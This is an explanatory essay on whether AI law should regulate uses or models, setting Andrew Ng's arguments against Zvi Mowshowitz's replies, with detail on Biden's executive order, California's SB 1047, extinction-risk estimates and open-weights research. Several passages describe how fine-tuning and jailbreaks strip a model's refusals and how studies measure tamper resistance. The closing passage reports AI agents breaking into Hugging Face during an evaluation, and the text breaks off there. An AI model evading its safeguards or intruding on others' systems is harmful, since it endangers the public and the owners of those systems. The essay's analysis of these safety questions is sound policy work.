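# Regulate AI uses or AI models? Andrew Ng's argument and Zvi Mowshowitz's reply

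## The dispute and the two measures that prompted it

Lawmakers who want to limit harm from artificial intelligence have to decide whether to regulate the uses of AI systems or the models underlying them. A use-based rule attaches legal duties to particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or deciding who gets a loan. A model-based rule attaches duties to training, holding or releasing a model, whatever anyone later does with it. The choice became practical in the United States in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the federal government. It came up again in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models.

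Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argued for use-based rules on both occasions. He thinks the law should require medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars to be safe and fair, but should not regulate the technology inside them. Ng founded the Google Brain research group and was among the critics of SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). He later founded DeepLearning.AI, an online AI education company, and writes a regular letter in its newsletter, The Batch.

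Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter with weekly AI updates and clause-by-clause readings of bills and government orders. He holds that a sufficiently capable model can be dangerous before anyone builds a product with it, and that nobody can enforce rules on use once the model is public. He does not generally favour regulation. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz (2023) called himself "unusually sympathetic" to the fear that small rules grow into large ones, and said that on almost any other issue he would gladly side with the people he was criticising.

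Mowshowitz quoted one of Ng's posts and replied to it, but the two men did not debate. Ng addressed his own writing to senators and to readers of The Batch. Most replies to Mowshowitz have come from other people, including the policy researcher Dean Ball.

### From training to use

To train a general-purpose model, engineers run a very large body of text, images or other data through a program that adjusts the model's weights. These are the numbers that help determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers and regulators measure the amount of computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

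The developer then keeps the trained model on its own machines while staff test it. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng described a system at this point as technology, "essentially a piece of math" with many possible applications, because no end-user can reach it yet. Staff can also use the model inside the company, for instance to write code, but Ng does not treat this use separately. He goes straight from testing and experimentation to engineers who build software for a particular purpose.

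A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers, where the model answers customers' requests. The developer can then see those requests and cut customers off. In 2024, OpenAI banned the accounts of five disinformation campaigns that it found had used its models, according to The Batch's *The AI PC Arrives, OpenAI Used For Disinformation* (2024). Or the developer can publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter this open-weights model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

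Many finished models go through another round of training, called fine-tuning, before they reach their final use. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour using additional data, at a small fraction of the original training cost. A medical software firm might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model to stop it from refusing requests.

Finally, engineers build the model into a product. A diagnostic program is an application in Ng's sense, just as a blender is an application of the electric motor. He seems to count a general chat service as one too. In his Senate statement, Ng wrote that a company whose system chats with 100 million users creates much greater risk than a research project with 100 users, and he proposed duties that grow with an application's reach.

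The two kinds of rule apply at different points along this path:

| Stage | Model-based rule | Use-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Applies: the developer may have to report the run or write a safety plan | Does not apply |
| Testing and internal running | Applies: the developer may have to test for dangerous abilities and guard the weights against theft | Applies only if staff use the model for a regulated purpose, such as screening job applicants |
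| Release through servers | Applies before customers get access | Applies if the service has a regulated purpose or, on Ng's proposal, a large reach |
| Release as open weights | Applies before publication | Does not apply to publication, only to what each later user does |
| Fine-tuning | Applies to the original developer or the fine-tuner, depending on how lawmakers write the rule | Does not apply until someone uses the result |
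| Building into a product | Adds little, beyond duties the developer already has | Applies: the maker must meet the standards for that kind of product |

### The executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has a little under 20,000 words and sets out eight principles, including safety, competition, civil rights and privacy. Subsection 4.2 is the most relevant here. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

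Subsection 4.2 set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Companies had to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below their maximum. Biden meant the figures as a stopgap, and told the Secretary of Commerce to define better technical conditions and keep them up to date.

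According to the White House fact sheet, companies had to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They did not need permission to go ahead. Mowshowitz (2023), in *On the Executive Order*, read the subsection as letting a developer do what it wanted once it had reported the training run and its safety precautions. The economist Samuel Hammond, whose reaction Mowshowitz reprinted, noted that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for reporting, and that the rule might not bind anyone until after 2025.

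Biden's order had a name for the models it was meant to catch, "dual-use foundation model", and the definition is a clear example of model-based thinking. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text gives three examples of such tasks:

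- making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep people from using these abilities. The definition was based on what the model could do, whether or not anyone had yet used it that way.

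Much of the remaining text dealt with particular applications and harms. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it vulnerable to failures and attacks, and the Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for financial institutions on AI-related cybersecurity. Agencies that fund life-science research had to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Other parts called for guidance to landlords on discriminatory algorithms, best practices for AI in sentencing and policing, a safety programme for AI in healthcare, and work on AI in schools and workplaces.

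Mowshowitz cited these parts against critics who wanted the government to regulate applications, writing that almost the entire order already did examine applications. That is a fair description of its subject matter. But most of those sections called for agency reports and guidance, as he had pointed out, and placed few direct duties on the people who build or use AI products. The order Biden signed did not do much to regulate either applications or models, and both sides were arguing largely about what it might lead to.

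President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register, addressed frontier models again, with a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

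### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, as Mowshowitz recounted in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have gone well beyond reporting. Developers of the largest models would have had to take precautions and could have been taken to court over them.

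The bill covered few developers. A model fell under it only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model took on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then, so the dollar threshold would determine who was covered. A university laboratory or start-up that spent less had almost no duties under the bill, though some of its whistleblower protections still applied.

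The final text does not clearly cover models that were fine-tuned cheaply. In Mowshowitz's summary, the original developer stayed responsible for any version that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Read literally, however, the clause on fine-tuned copies covers only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the small modifications that most people would make. Mowshowitz's version makes more sense as policy and is probably what the drafters intended, but a court would have had to depart from the literal wording to adopt it.

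The harms in question, called "critical harm", included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

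A developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer could still publish weights. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its precautions, its testing procedure and when it would order a shutdown. The public would get a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the full one.

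The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it for anything beyond those three purposes. These rules also covered a developer that used an untested model internally, a case that does not clearly fit Ng's division into technology and applications.

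Once the model was in use, the developer had to:

- review its precautions every year and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit report;
- send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, among them the theft or escape of a model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

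The whistleblower provisions barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner. An employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law and even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to do so.

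Several of these provisions date from August 2024, when legislators amended the bill, partly as the AI company Anthropic had suggested. By Mowshowitz's account, the amendments dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, moved specific tests from before training to before deployment, and required developers to publish their protocols. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care, the common-law standard of what a reasonable person would do to avoid harming others.

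The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*), so none of its duties took effect.

### The main texts in order

Ng and Mowshowitz wrote about different drafts of the California bill. Ng's letter of June 2024 attacks a "hazardous capability" designation that the final text no longer contains, while Mowshowitz's guide describes the bill after the August amendments. The principal texts on each side appeared in this order:

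- 31 October 2023: Ng (2023) posts his objections to the executive order, the day after Biden signs it.
- Early November 2023: Mowshowitz quotes the post and replies to it in *Reactions to the Executive Order*.
- 6 December 2023: Ng takes part in the eighth Senate forum on AI, which deals with risk, and submits his written statement. AI Fund, the investment firm he runs, publishes it on 11 December.
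- 5 June 2024: Ng's letter on SB 1047 appears in The Batch (2024) under the title *Blenders Versus Bombs*.
- 20 August 2024: Mowshowitz publishes his *Guide to SB 1047*, eight days before the Assembly votes.

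## Andrew Ng's case for regulating applications

Ng bases his case on an analogy with electric motors. In his Senate statement, he pointed out that the same kind of motor can go into a blender or an electric car. A regulator can list a blender's benefits and dangers and set standards for it, but cannot do this for a motor alone, because the motor might end up in almost anything. Ng thinks the same is true of a trained AI model.

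In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, his letter against SB 1047, he used the same motor example to distinguish technology from applications, and added dialysis machines and guided bombs to his examples. A government can require dialysis machines to be safe and ban certain munitions without passing a law on motors.

### Horsepower and liability

Biden's executive order selected AI models by how much computation was used to train them. Ng compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. He accepted that a 100-horsepower motor, which suits an electric car, can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor, which suits a powerful blender. But he said either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory or power an armed drone. Similarly, he argued, both small and large AI models can give bad medical advice, generate disinformation or control weapons.

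These examples show that small models can cause harm, but not that they can cause as much harm as large ones. A compute threshold could still be useful if only large models can do the worst damage.

Ng also used the analogy of a motor to attack the liability provisions of SB 1047. If a law made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes. The law might stop some people from building guided bombs, but everyone would lose blenders, electric cars and dialysis machines. His hypothetical law imposes liability for every misuse, which is stricter than the duty of reasonable care in the bill's final text.

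Ng thought the bill unfair partly because nobody knows how to build a model that others cannot adapt to harmful uses. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings steer the model's behaviour. Ng noted that there is no known defence against someone fine-tuning an open-weights model to remove this training. Users can also get round a closed model's refusals with carefully written prompts, known as jailbreaks. Ng concluded that a developer cannot reasonably be held responsible for what strangers do with its model, but Mowshowitz concludes from the same facts that if nobody can control a model after release, the developer should have to check it beforehand.

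### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety and context

Ng cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, for the general principle behind the motor analogy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most questions about a model's safety cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use it.

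Their main example is the phishing email. An attacker asks a model to write a message telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that she should open the attachment. Many honest office emails contain the same request. The danger is in the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about bioweapons. Because most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, a developer could guarantee that a model never helped only by making it refuse all bioengineering requests. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

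This is a strong argument against expecting developers to train misuse out of a model. It does not settle whether releasing a more capable model makes attacks easier or more common. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as a separate, empirical question about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other tools. A larger group they had worked with judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection but substantial for non-consensual intimate images.

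Ng's version of the thesis is also broader than Narayanan and Kapoor's. He wrote that safety is a property of applications, not models, while they allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument weaker for accidents. They also wanted anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and they thought developers morally ought to bear some of the costs of harmful uses. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argued that some safeguards belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote is compatible with his view.

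### The rules Ng supports

Ng wants a good deal of regulation, as long as it applies to products. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he praised the parts of the European Union's AI Act that deal with software for sorting job applications or predicting crime. He objected to the reporting requirements it would place on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on.

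Ng proposed duties that grow with an application's reach. He modelled them on workplace safety, where the federal regulator demands more of large employers than of small ones. A start-up with 100 users would face few requirements, and by the time it had millions of users it could afford to comply. Ng criticised compute as a crude proxy for danger, but the number of users is also a proxy. It is a sensible measure for misinformation, which does more damage the more people see it, but works less well for rare and severe harms, because one user might be enough to cause them.

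He also wanted Congress to broaden the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a pending bill that would have required social media companies to share data with outside researchers. Ng would have applied it to any company that delivers content to a large audience, and given access to government agencies, academics and journalists. He gave the example of YouTube, whose staff were not broadly aware for years that its recommendation system was amplifying hateful content. Companion chatbots that manipulate lonely users might go unnoticed in the same way. He also asked for more money for federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to estimate how likely various AI disasters are.

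In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology* (2024), Ng welcomed two measures from that year that show what he considers a good rule: the Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to impose civil penalties on people who create or distribute non-consensual deepfake pornography. The Senate had passed the bill unanimously, and the House had yet to vote. The bill would apply whether the offender made the image with an AI model or drew it by hand in Microsoft Paint. The ban on fake reviews likewise places no duty on model developers, and Ng doubted that any such duty could work, because a model has no way to distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a false one.

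Both rules deal with harms that courts and regulators can punish afterwards, one offender at a time. A few cases will go unpunished, but the penalties can still deter others. Ng's approach is most convincing for harms like these.

### The estimate of extinction risk

Punishment after a catastrophe is of little use, so Ng also had to argue that AI catastrophes are very unlikely. In his Senate statement, he tried to quantify the risk that an AI system takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years by listing the steps that would have to happen, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities.

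- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading systems fail to identify it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

The product is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million per century. Ng added that, at that rate, one would expect extinction from this cause about once in a billion years. This assumes the risk is the same every century, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so quickly. He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the true risk was "vanishingly small".

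Multiplying is correct only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given. With A, B and C for the three steps, the formula is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Ng's wording fits this formula, but his reasons do not. For the second step he cited society's growing ability to identify AI risks, and for the third the safeguards around nuclear weapons. These suggest that people would catch or stop a typical faulty system. But the formula's second step concerns a system that has already gone rogue despite its developer's training and testing, and the third concerns one that has also escaped detection by every other leading system. Such a system would probably be unusually good at deception, and so more likely to get past the remaining safeguards. The other leading systems might also share its faults if they were trained in similar ways.

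The result is very sensitive to these judgements. The first row below has Ng's figures, and the others are illustrations rather than estimates by anyone:

| Assumption | A | B given A | C given A and B | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Other systems often miss the rogue one | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 200,000 |
| A system that escapes detection is also hard to contain | 0.1% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
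| Leading systems also go rogue more often | 1% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |

Ng gave little support for the 0.1% in the first step. He wrote that today's advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had found today's AI very good at avoiding accidental harm. But the estimate covers the next hundred years, and most of the systems it applies to do not exist yet.

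It also leaves out other routes to extinction and every disaster short of it, including the mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 was about. Ng discussed bioweapons and cyberattacks separately and gave no figures for them. He wrote that the laboratory work behind a bioweapon remains very difficult even with a chatbot's advice, just as winning an Olympic medal does after a chatbot tells you to find a good coach and train hard. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be turning out cheap new cures before terrorists could build new pathogens. On cyberattacks, he thought defenders gain when flaws become easier to find, because they can patch them. But he saw a danger if a hostile state used advanced AI against a target without comparable AI, such as a regional bank.

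Much of Ng's argument depends on these risks being low. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths over a century, and few people would slow a useful technology to prevent them. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is 8 million, and the case for some precaution before release is much stronger. Ng also thinks that AI can help against pandemics and climate change, and that talk of extinction discourages students from entering the field and distracts lawmakers from products that are already harmful. These considerations could outweigh a small risk of catastrophe, but probably not a large one.

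### Four premises

Ng does not set out his premises in a list, but his conclusion that lawmakers should leave models alone relies on four claims:

1. A model does no serious harm until someone applies it. This is why he calls a model in a data centre technology, whatever it is able to do.
2. The authorities can find and regulate the people who apply it. Otherwise a ban on harmful applications would have little effect on the worst offenders.
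3. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, as horsepower is for motors.
4. Duties on developers cost more than they prevent.

Ng described the burden on developers most fully in the letter that opens *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance* (2024), an issue of The Batch. The draft of SB 1047 he had read required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, an analysis of the harms their model might cause. Leading researchers disagree about those harms, so he did not see how a small team could confidently sign such a statement. He also worried that a jury might decide years later that precautions taken in good faith had not been "reasonable". Large companies could pay for lawyers and auditors, but many open-source contributors have no revenue and might stop releasing models.

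### Ng's letters of 2025 and 2026

Ng still opposes legal duties on model developers, but in 2026 he accepted that a new model had created a real security risk.

Ng's letters of 2025 mostly restate his earlier position. In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), he compared AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until someone uses it. He conceded that a badly built aeroplane is dangerous even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He grouped AI with laptops because it has many uses, but a general-purpose machine can also be badly built. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation* (July 2025), he regretted that Congress had not put a moratorium on state AI laws, though he thought ten years might have been too long and suggested two. He criticised New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act for imposing duties on model builders,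 and preferred a Texas law that legislators had narrowed to specific applications. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (March 2026), he supported a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

Then Anthropic developed Mythos, a model that was much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities in code. Trump responded in June 2026 with the executive order on frontier models. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), Ng called the order "a reasonable compromise", though a close call. He still expected defenders to benefit in the long run, but he wanted to shorten the period in which well-resourced attackers could exploit flaws that defenders had not yet patched. He had described this danger to the Senate in 2023 with the example of the regional bank, as a qualification to his argument. Now he thought it justified government action.

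The order's framework applies to models, whatever their eventual use. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the government may preview. But participation is voluntary, so Ng could support the framework without accepting that developers should have legal duties. In the same letter, he again opposed holding model trainers liable when other people misuse their models.

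Two weeks later, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he discussed Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic's limits on using it for hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified to him, but he objected to its restrictions on AI research, which he saw as a way to hinder competitors. He also opposed the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using either model. The department lifted the directive less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

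Ng's view of the companies seems not to have changed. In August 2026 he was still accusing a handful of large laboratories of spreading fear to get regulation that would burden their competitors, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a brief summary of a video interview.

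## Can a model do harm before anyone applies it?

Mowshowitz mainly disputed Ng's first premise, that a model does no serious harm until someone applies it. His reply in *Reactions to the Executive Order* follows several posts by people who wanted the government to leave models alone. In one of them, Ng wrote that AI should be regulated "at the application layer" and that reporting duties tend to get heavier over time, though he admitted that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source. In another, the founder of the start-up Playground AI wrote "Regulate applications, not technology", which Ng used as a title the following year.

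Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that someone could build a killer robot from a small image-recognition model, a robot dog and a gun, using a fraction of the computation that goes into a language model. He concluded that the law should govern actions and outcomes. Mowshowitz answered Fan's post and two others together.

### Why capability might be enough

Fan's image-recognition model is harmless until someone connects it to a gun. Mowshowitz thinks a very capable general model is different: "with sufficiently capable and available AI the technology implies its application". He gives two reasons, one about people and one about the model itself.

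Mowshowitz argued that once a model's weights are public, people will do everything they can with it, including whatever modifying it makes possible. Forbidding some uses will not stop them. On this argument, a person still has to apply the model, but lawmakers can assume that somebody will.

Mowshowitz also argued that an existentially dangerous system is dangerous even if nobody applies it. He wrote that, far enough into the future, a sufficiently capable AI could doom humanity through only a text window that a person reads, and that without the window it might find some physical trick instead. This is a forecast about systems that nobody had built in 2023, and he gave no probability for it.

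The argument about people is easier to assess. It is too strong if taken literally, since people do not do everything they could. But suppose that N people can run a model, that each has a probability p of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, and that each attempt succeeds with probability q. If they act independently, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − pq)^N

If a model has 10 million users and one in a million would try to cause a catastrophe, there would be ten attempts on average. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the probability of a catastrophe is about 63%. If one in a thousand succeeds, it is about 1%. These numbers are only illustrations. Publishing the weights increases the number of users and leaves the developer unable to cut anyone off. Mowshowitz expects the chance that an attempt succeeds to rise as models improve, while Ng's remarks about bioweapons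 are reasons to think it will stay low.

### Unenforceable rules or intrusive monitoring

A government could let developers publish their models and then regulate what people do with them. Mowshowitz thinks that if the government merely announces which uses are illegal, the people it most needs to stop will ignore it. Enforcing the rule, he says, would require "a vastly more intrusive monitoring system", because someone would have to check every command given to every sufficiently general model. A rule on training would only require the government to watch large concentrations of computing power.

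Jeremie Harris made a similar point to Canada's parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can list all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so regulating them one at a time is a losing game of whac-a-mole. He applied this argument only to the more extreme risks. Mowshowitz also limited his claim. He accepted that most of the executive order dealt with applications, and he defended targeting models themselves only in the case of future frontier systems, where he saw no alternative.

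The dilemma leaves out how most laws are enforced. Police investigate fraud when a victim complains, without reading everyone's letters, and the bans on fake reviews and deepfake pornography that Ng praised can work the same way. But enforcement that starts with a complaint does little against catastrophes or against offenders who do not care about being caught.

Monitoring is also a smaller change for closed models, because the developer already receives every request. And some attacks need materials that a government can control without monitoring anyone's computer. Mowshowitz's dilemma is therefore most serious for catastrophic misuse of open-weights models, especially when the attacker needs only a computer, as in a cyberattack.

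Rules on training could also become intrusive. Mowshowitz quoted the investor Paul Graham, who warned that because computing power grows exponentially, a government that regulates it will end up regulating private individuals' computers. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a real drawback. He wished for a better option but said many clever people had looked for one without success.

The fast.ai essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) opposes model-based rules for a different reason. It accepts that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model won't be misused, just as nobody can build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. But it argues that if only a few companies have access to the full models, they will gain enormous power over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. This objection is harder for Mowshowitz to answer than the motor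 analogy, because the essay accepts that models are dangerous and still favours releasing them.

### Do defenders benefit from open models?

Ng told the Senate that some of the most secure software is open source, because anyone can inspect it and flaws get patched quickly. He expected open-sourcing AI to make it safer too. This is plausible for faults that researchers can find by studying a model, such as a tendency to give bad medical advice, but less convincing for deliberate misuse. Users of open-source software protect themselves by installing the patched version, whereas an attacker can keep using an old open model after its developer releases one with better refusals.

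Open models can still help defenders find flaws in their own systems. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders act, and Ng's example of a regional bank shows that some will be slow. Mowshowitz was much more pessimistic, writing that if enough bad actors get unrestricted models at the cutting edge, he had "zero idea how that could end non-badly". He did not compare the gains to each side, so he was stating his expectations more than answering Ng.

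### Are bioweapons still too hard to make?

Ng said most of the biologists he had consulted thought a bioweapon would be hard to create even with AI. Katie Link, who worked at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, agreed in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted. She thought the main obstacle was the slow, expensive and unpredictable laboratory work, since much of the know-how was already online.

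*AI biorisk a dose of reality*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, develops the point into an argument against model-based rules. It argues that even with a model's help, making a novel bioweapon takes expertise, equipment and the capacity to run experiments, and a group that had all of these would probably not need the model. It concludes that governments should focus on the specialised physical supply chains, which are easier to control than software.

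This leaves out the people in between. A trained biologist who lacks experience with one technique might benefit a great deal from good advice. AI companies have also been less confident than Ng. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or produce such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Both companies were taking precautions, and neither statement establishes that the model could provide this help.

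Mowshowitz replied to Link's worry that security rules would slow legitimate research, and thought the precautions were worth the delay. He did not dispute how difficult the laboratory work is. Link welcomed the order's stronger checks on purchases of synthetic DNA. So both sides support physical controls, but they disagree about whether those controls are enough.

### Marginal risk and stronger defences

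Kapoor and other researchers proposed in 2024 judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. This test is sensible because withholding a model does little good if an attacker can find the same instructions through a search engine.

But the test can prevent harm only if the developer applies it before publishing the weights, which means studying the model and the versions that attackers could make by fine-tuning it. A government that made the test compulsory would be imposing a duty on the developer, the kind of rule that Ng opposes.

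The test can also miss risk that builds up gradually, because people judge each new model against existing tools, including the models published before it. Ten releases could each add little enough risk to pass, yet add a lot together. Comparing a model with existing tools can also favour release, since withholding it achieves little when an equally good one is already public. O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier research, put open models only six to twelve months behind closed ones. With a gap that short, a developer that keeps its weights private only delays the danger.

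Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the targets. According to Mowshowitz, they had lost hope of keeping capable AI away from bad actors and welcomed the parts of the executive order that dealt with defence. He agreed that better defences were "a great idea on the margin" and worth having even if people exaggerate the threat from AI, but he did not think they would be enough against the most capable models. A few months' delay is also useful if defenders spend it patching their systems, which was Ng's reason for supporting the voluntary previews in Trump's order of June 2026.

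### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

Publishing a model's weights would be safer if developers could build in safeguards that nobody could remove. Ng had already noted that fine-tuning can remove a model's training to refuse requests. Developers can also try to suppress a finished model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. But O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods of both kinds failed after at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

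They tried removing the dangerous material before training instead. They first used a keyword filter to find biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. In the stricter version, they discarded every document the filter caught, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents during the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

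The researchers tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on general knowledge. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the earlier safeguards did. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the older methods.

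O'Brien and colleagues also found some clear weaknesses:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a second safeguard helped, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text.
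- The models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered mainly multiple-choice questions. Stronger attacks might recover more.

The weakness to supplied documents may matter less than it seems because, as the researchers point out, an attacker who can find the right documents could read them without the model. They also suggest that good fine-tuning data could be hard to get, since the relatively harmless data and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. But this would not stop a well-funded group, and once somebody had assembled the data, others could copy it.

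*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the filtered and unfiltered models and found that filtering's apparent advantage could disappear or even reverse for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weights models and nine kinds of attack, and reports that current safeguards added after the main training largely failed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even an attack of several thousand steps may cost only tens of dollars. The same review found only one frontier open-weights model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

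This evidence supports Mowshowitz's view that people can undo a public model's safeguards, but it does not show how much damage they will do afterwards. Filtering is still promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge comes from a fairly small set of documents. It would probably be harder to use against hacking, because a model that writes and checks code well has already learned much of what it needs to find flaws.

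### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. The main source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

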